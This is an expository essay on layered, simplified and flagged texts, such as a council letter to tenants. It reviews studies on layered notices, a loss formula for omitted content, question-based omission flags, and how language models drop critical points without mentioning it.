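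The results for individual questions are more informative than the averages. One layered notice put the link for leaving the company's marketing list in its first layer, and 92% of its readers answered correctly when asked whether such a link existed. Another had only a link to "our Web form", which readers had to click to learn its purpose, and 18% answered correctly. McDonald and colleagues inferred from results like these that few people went past the first page. They concluded that a layered notice in effect hides information unless its one-page summary can cover every topic readers care about.

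The researchers had seen the same habit in earlier tests. Privacy Finder normally shows the most important points and lets readers expand the rest, but people rarely expanded anything. For this experiment, the researchers therefore put the whole report on one page, and this format without layers did best on the telemarketing question.

Readers also rated the layered notices as easier to understand than the other two formats, even though they answered questions about them less accurately. A council that asks tenants whether they like the short letter may likewise conclude wrongly that they understand it.

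These participants had a question and a reason to look for the answer. Someone who opens a letter at home has neither, so the share who read further could well be lower.

### Whether decisions improve

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the summary prospectus with 186 administrative and technical staff at Harvard. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. To give them some reason to choose well, the researchers later paid each person 0.1% of the value of one of the two portfolios, or roughly $100.

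A third of the participants received only the full prospectuses and a third only the summaries. The rest received the summaries and could ask for the full documents, as investors can under the SEC's rule. Very few asked, so the researchers analysed the two summary groups together.

People who had the summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 minutes for people who had the full prospectuses. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in the fees they paid, the past returns of the funds they chose or their confidence in the result.

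This meets Hsu and Tan's standard that a summary should lead to the same decision as the full text, but the decisions were poor with either document. Half of the participants knew that their investment would last only one month, too short for a fund to earn back a large sales charge. They still chose funds whose charges averaged 3%, two percentage points more than the cheapest available. To justify that, they would have had to expect returns 24 percentage points a year higher than the cheapest funds'. The summary listed the charges, so having the right information in the first layer didn't ensure that people understood or used it.

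The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that layering saves readers time and leaves them choosing no worse than they would with a long document they don't use well. It is weaker evidence for layering the council letter, because a tenant whose short version omits the review doesn't know there is a choice to make, while an investor who skips the full prospectus does.

### What postponing a unit costs

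A simple model makes the cost explicit. Let w be a unit's importance weight and p the share of readers who open the layer that contains it. If the officer moves the unit out of the first layer, the average loss per reader is:

loss = w × (1 − p)

Moving a unit to the linked layer loses its weight times 1 − p, where p is the share of readers who open that layer. The loss is the unit's full weight if nobody opens the layer and zero if everybody does. The tenant gave the right to a review (C) a weight of 9. If 5% of tenants open the full letter, moving C there loses 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, nearly as much as deleting it. Beshears and colleagues don't say exactly how many people asked for the full prospectus, but 5% would be about three of the 62 who could have done so.

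The next table applies the formula to the whole letter, using the tenant's weights.

| First layer | The other four units | Loss to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, G (the council's choice) | Deleted | 23 |
| A, B, F, G | In a layer that 5% open | 21.85 |
| A, C, D, H (the tenant's choice) | Deleted | 12 |
| A, C, D, H | In a layer that 5% open | 11.4 |

Adding a link to the council's version saves the average tenant about one point, while choosing a better first layer saves 11. The council's version with a link would match the tenant's version without one only if about 48% of tenants opened the full letter. A layered text still requires ranking the content to choose what goes in the first layer, but a poor ranking does slightly less harm.

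The formula overstates the loss from leaving some units out of the short text, because the readers who need a unit may be much more likely to look for it. Few tenants want the regulation (E), but a welfare adviser does and will almost certainly open the full letter to find it, so p is close to 1 for that reader. Layering works best in cases like this, and the SEC divided the shareholder report between ordinary investors and professionals in the same way.

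For other units, the formula underestimates the loss. Suppose 30% of tenants open the full letter at some point, but only 5% do so in the first two weeks. The 14-day rule (D) is useless to anyone who reads it later, so its p is 5%, and moving it loses 7.6 points instead of 5.6. Tenants are more likely to read the duty to report changes (F) in time, because a pay rise may prompt them to go back and check. Content belongs in the first layer if it has an early deadline or if readers don't know to look for it. The full text can hold content that readers will notice is missing when they need it.

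### Texts that expand on request

With a language model, a writer doesn't have to prepare every layer in advance. Qlarify, a research system from 2023, let readers select a phrase in a scientific paper's abstract. A model then added detail from the full paper and showed the passages it used. A tenant with a chatbot and the full letter can do much the same by asking what "review" means or what happens after 14 days.

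Expanding a phrase takes less effort than opening a long document and searching it, so p may be higher than in the 2008 experiments. But readers can only expand what is on the page. If the first layer never mentions a review, they have no phrase to expand to read about it, so someone still has to make sure that the first layer includes at least a few words on each important topic.

Nobody can check an expansion that a model writes on the spot, as with the benefits conversation Rodgers describes. For a letter to a thousand tenants, the council can avoid this by linking to the original sentence or to an explanation an officer has already approved. The model would then only have to find the right passage.

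### When the reader can't use the full text

Layering depends on people being able to read the longer version when they open it. Tenants may need Easy Read because the full letter is too hard for them, in which case a link to that letter doesn't help.

The formula can account for this if p counts only readers who both open a layer and can use it. If half of the tenants open the full letter but only one in five of those understands it, p is 10%, and moving the review there loses 8.1 of its 9 points. Keeping the source text beneath the simplified one, as Kumar and colleagues' regional group does, makes checking easier for an editor or a supporter but helps a tenant reading alone much less.

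The second layer should therefore be longer than the first without being harder. It can give the reason, the duties and the warning about overpayments in equally short sentences, with room for explanations that didn't fit in the first layer. Adding "A review means that a different officer checks the decision" brings the 72-word layer to 82 words, still shorter than the original letter. The lawyer's wording can go in the last layer, where an adviser will look for it. The council then has one more text to check for accuracy, but tenants who want to know more don't have to read the version they couldn't follow.

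## Telling readers what was left out

A link to the full letter is of little use to a tenant who sees no reason to open it. An omission flag gives readers a reason, because it is a note that something is missing, sometimes with a description of what it is.

Readers seldom suspect on their own that information is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some people full information about an issue and others only half of it. According to *Why Are We Convinced We Know What We Don't?*, an article about the experiment, the second group believed they had just as much information as the first and felt equally able to decide. The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers advise assuming some relevant information is missing, but few people will do that with every letter they open. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* points out that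 a cue can correct this kind of error, but readers need someone else to provide it.

### Five kinds of flag

Suppose the council sends the version it prefers (A, B, F and G), which omits the right to ask for a review (C). It could flag the omission in any of these ways.

| Kind of flag | Example for unit C | Words | What the tenant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | This is a shortened letter. | 5 | Something is missing |
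| Count or category | Left out: one of your rights. | 6 | What sort of thing is missing |
| Mark at the cut | […] after the reason for the change | 0 | Where something is missing |
| Question, linked to its answer | Can I challenge this, and by when? | 7 | A challenge may be possible, and there may be a deadline |
| Named fact, linked to the full letter | Left out: your right to a review (one month to ask). | 11 | Almost everything in C |

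The council's version has 38 words, which leaves six. The notice, the category and the mark fit, but the question has seven words and the named fact has 11. The named fact is only one word shorter than the sentence it stands for, so an officer who has room for it should find room for one more word and keep the sentence.

An ellipsis adds no words, but it suits quotations better than rewrites. Readers of a quotation know that the dots stand for a cut. When a model rewords and reorders a letter to a tenant, a missing sentence may no longer have an obvious place, and the tenant could take the dots for a pause.

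On a screen, the officer can save space by hiding a flag's details behind a symbol, but the tenant then has to open the symbol to read them.

### Question flags in INFOLOSSQA

*INFOLOSSQA* is the most developed method for using questions to flag lost information. Trienes and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of randomised medical trials. Three linguistics students then compared each simplified abstract with its original and wrote a question and answer for each loss they noticed. They also marked the passage in the original that supported the answer and, for an oversimplification, the vague words in the simplified abstract.

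Simplifying an abstract can remove dozens of figures and details, and listing them all would overwhelm readers. The annotators therefore imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, and wrote questions only about lost details that might matter to that patient. Two annotators worked on each abstract independently, usually for about 22 minutes.

They wrote 1,000 pairs, of which 74.1% concerned content that GPT-4 had oversimplified and 25.9% content it had deleted. The methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the pairs and the conclusions for only 3.5%. About a third of the questions asked how the researchers had done something, such as measuring patients' need for opioids, and a quarter asked what a vague term referred to. GPT-4 tended to oversimplify how a study worked. Questions about causes and consequences made up 25.5% of those on deleted content, compared with 4.6%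 of those on oversimplified content.

### Questions that make sense without the original

The question has to make sense to a reader who hasn't seen the original or the answer. Linguists call this requirement givenness. The question may use only ideas that the simplified text mentions, that a reader can infer from it, or that most people know. If the question is about a vague phrase, it can draw only on the text up to and including that phrase, so that someone who has read only that far can understand it.

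For the simplified study of arm exercise with electrical stimulation (EMS), the question "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" follows the rule. "Did EMS improve training in acute and chronic applications?" breaks it, because only someone who had read the original would know that the study covered both single and repeated sessions.

In the council's version, "How long do I have to ask for a review?" breaks the rule because the letter never mentions a review. "Can I challenge this, and by when?" follows it, since most people know they can sometimes challenge a decision. If the version kept the 14-day rule (D) but not C, the first question would also follow the rule, because D mentions a review. So someone has to rewrite the questions for each version.

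The rule makes questions clear but limits what readers can learn from them. A tenant can't tell from "Can I challenge this?" whether the answer is yes. The tenant would learn more from a flag that names the review, but the letter hasn't explained what the review is.

### How reliably people and models find the losses

The annotators often disagreed about what was worth asking. They agreed moderately (an alpha of 0.50) on whether a sentence of the original had lost anything. Their F1 score on the exact words they marked was 0.17, or 0.34 when a partial overlap counted as a match. Two annotators who marked the same words sometimes asked different questions.

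Trienes and colleagues also tested three language models and a program that split the original into small facts and checked whether the simplified text implied each one. GPT-4 found the right supporting passage for 98% of its questions and answered 94% of them correctly, but it missed 68.4% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had written, and half of its answers contained unexplained jargon. The program missed fewer pairs (57.2%), but it wrote an average of 16.5 questions per abstract, compared with 9.6 from the two annotators together.

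The overlap is low partly because people disagree, and no model can match two annotators who notice different things. The GPT-4 results also came from a single prompt with one example. A current model would probably do better, but its choice of which losses matter to the reader would still be a guess.

The flags also take up a lot of space. An annotator wrote an average of 4.8 question-and-answer pairs per abstract, each about 42 tokens long (counting words and punctuation marks). Adding them lengthens the average simplified abstract from 271 tokens to about 471, compared with 312 in the original. Adding only the questions brings it to about 326. A reader who opened every answer would therefore read a longer text than the original, though in easier language. Trienes and colleagues didn't test whether the questions helped readers understand the trials.

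### Flags that ask for approval

An approval flag goes to the requester before anyone else sees the text. For the council letter, it could read: "This version omits the tenant's right to ask for a review within one month. You can keep it by dropping the reason for the change, which would bring the letter to 42 words." The flag can be as long as necessary because it isn't part of the letter. The officer also sees it in time to restore the sentence, whereas a flag in the finished letter leaves the tenant to find the missing information.

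The practitioners who wanted a warning when a tool shortens a list were asking for this kind of flag. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a fuller design for lawyers who use AI to summarise depositions, the sworn testimony witnesses give before a trial. The system lists the facts in the testimony and highlights where a summary covers them. It also lists facts the summary leaves out, so the lawyer can decide whether to add them.

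General warnings don't seem to make requesters more careful. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 669 people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their political opinion. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, people edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 57.8% of the time. The warnings had no reliable effect on either figure.

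But those warnings described what AI tends to do and didn't point to anything in the paragraph on the screen. A warning such as "This version omits the 14-day deadline" may work better because it gives an officer something specific to fix, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Whether models flag their own omissions

Models often leave things out without mentioning it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models 100 everyday questions whose answers had to include certain critical points. For example, when someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, the answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. When the model's memory stated that the user preferred short, simple answers, 78% to 96% of the answers that dropped a critical point gave no sign of the omission, depending on the model.

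Cahyono then tested two remedies on a harder case, in which the memory also described the user as anxious and the user asked the model to keep the answer simple. One was a short instruction never to omit anything that could change the user's decision, and to say in one line if the answer left out details. In the other, the model listed the points the user must know before it saw the user's preferences, then wrote a short answer that included those points.

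| Model | Missing a critical point, no remedy | With the instruction | With the list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

With the instruction to flag omissions, only 2% to 8% of answers left something out without saying so, but most of the missing points were still missing. A general notice that some details are omitted doesn't tell readers about carbon monoxide. Listing what must stay restored more content than the instruction did in every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, where the two worked about equally well. If an officer can add only one step to a prompt, the list is more useful than a request for a flag.

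The figures for unflagged gaps may be too low, because an answer counted as flagging a gap if either of the two LLM judges rated it that way, and their ratings often differed.

### What can go wrong with flags

People stop noticing warnings they see all the time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear while people use chatbots, recommends putting the most consequential ones first and limiting repetition. A council that prints "This is a shortened letter" on everything it sends can expect tenants to ignore it within a few months.

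If the council flags only the most consequential omissions, it again needs to rank information by importance. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, makes this ranking explicit by assessing whether a sentence belongs in the summary separately from whether the summary contains it. It learns what belongs from past summaries by clinicians, so its ranking reflects their habits. If the council's staff had always cut the 14-day rule from short letters, a system trained on those letters would cut it too and not flag the omission.

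Flagging some omissions can also make the rest of the text seem complete. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on disputed online content, which found that people believe unmarked items more when only some items carry a warning, even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label. A tenant who reads "Left out: the regulation we applied" may similarly conclude that the council cut nothing else, even if the review is also missing.

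Naming the most important omission and counting the others would reduce this risk. For the tenant's preferred version (A, C, D and H), the flag could be "Left out: your duty to report changes, and three other points". That is 11 words, one more than the duty takes up in the original letter, so the flag would have to go outside the 44 words.

The count is right only if the system has a record of every loss. Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges miss most omissions, so it is safer to make the flags from the list of units that the officer agreed to drop. That list covers every planned cut, but not a condition that the model left out by accident.

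### How readers respond

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the same shortened text with and without notices about omissions, measuring what readers checked, believed or did. Researchers have tested other kinds of notice, but those tests give only indirect evidence.

In *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, Khanna (2025) tested something close to a count of what was left out. In the study, 876 American adults spent 30 minutes searching for information on topics such as immigration and gun laws. About half of them saw a score showing how well the results they had viewed represented everything available. The lowest-ranked result this group clicked was about six places further down the list than in the other group, but they didn't click on significantly more results. Their overall open-mindedness didn't change significantly, though on one part of the questionnaire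 they were less resistant to facts that contradicted their beliefs. Participants had half an hour set aside for searching, which a tenant reading a letter doesn't have.

The evidence for general notices is weaker. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice, some with a notice such as "may be inaccurate or incomplete". The notice's position and size made no significant difference to how much influence people thought it had, and some people trusted the AI more because they took the notice as a sign of honesty. Even people who saw no notice rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top, so these ratings are weak evidence of what the notices did.

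Two other studies measured what people checked, with opposite results. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no note about the use of AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Both notes led people to check sources more often. The detailed note had the larger effect, but it also lowered their trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one type of detailed information about a model's uncertainty made people less likely to click on links. The researchers suggest that people felt able to judge the answer without looking further. An omission flag could also make readers less likely to check the original. That would do no harm if the flag named the review and its deadline, but a tenant told only that the summary omits "one of your rights" would still need to read the full letter.

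Questions and prompts have had mixed results. *MetaCues* (2026) gave people prompts to think critically while they searched with AI. Their searches became more varied on a musical topic, which they knew less about, but the effect was weaker when the topic was social media. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 20 people saw similar prompts and rated those that encouraged a broader perspective most helpful. They most often forgot prompts that appeared during pauses in their work, when they may have been deep in thought. A question at the end of a letter may therefore get more attention than one that interrupts it.

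A question flag also depends on people opening the answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on a source it cited. News readers in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) opened a cited article after 14.3% of their AI searches. If tenants opened the answer about the review at those rates, putting it behind a link would lose 8.9 or 7.7 of the 9 points the tenant gave it. The real loss would be smaller, because a tenant who reads "Can I challenge this, and by when?" and never clicks can still phone the council.
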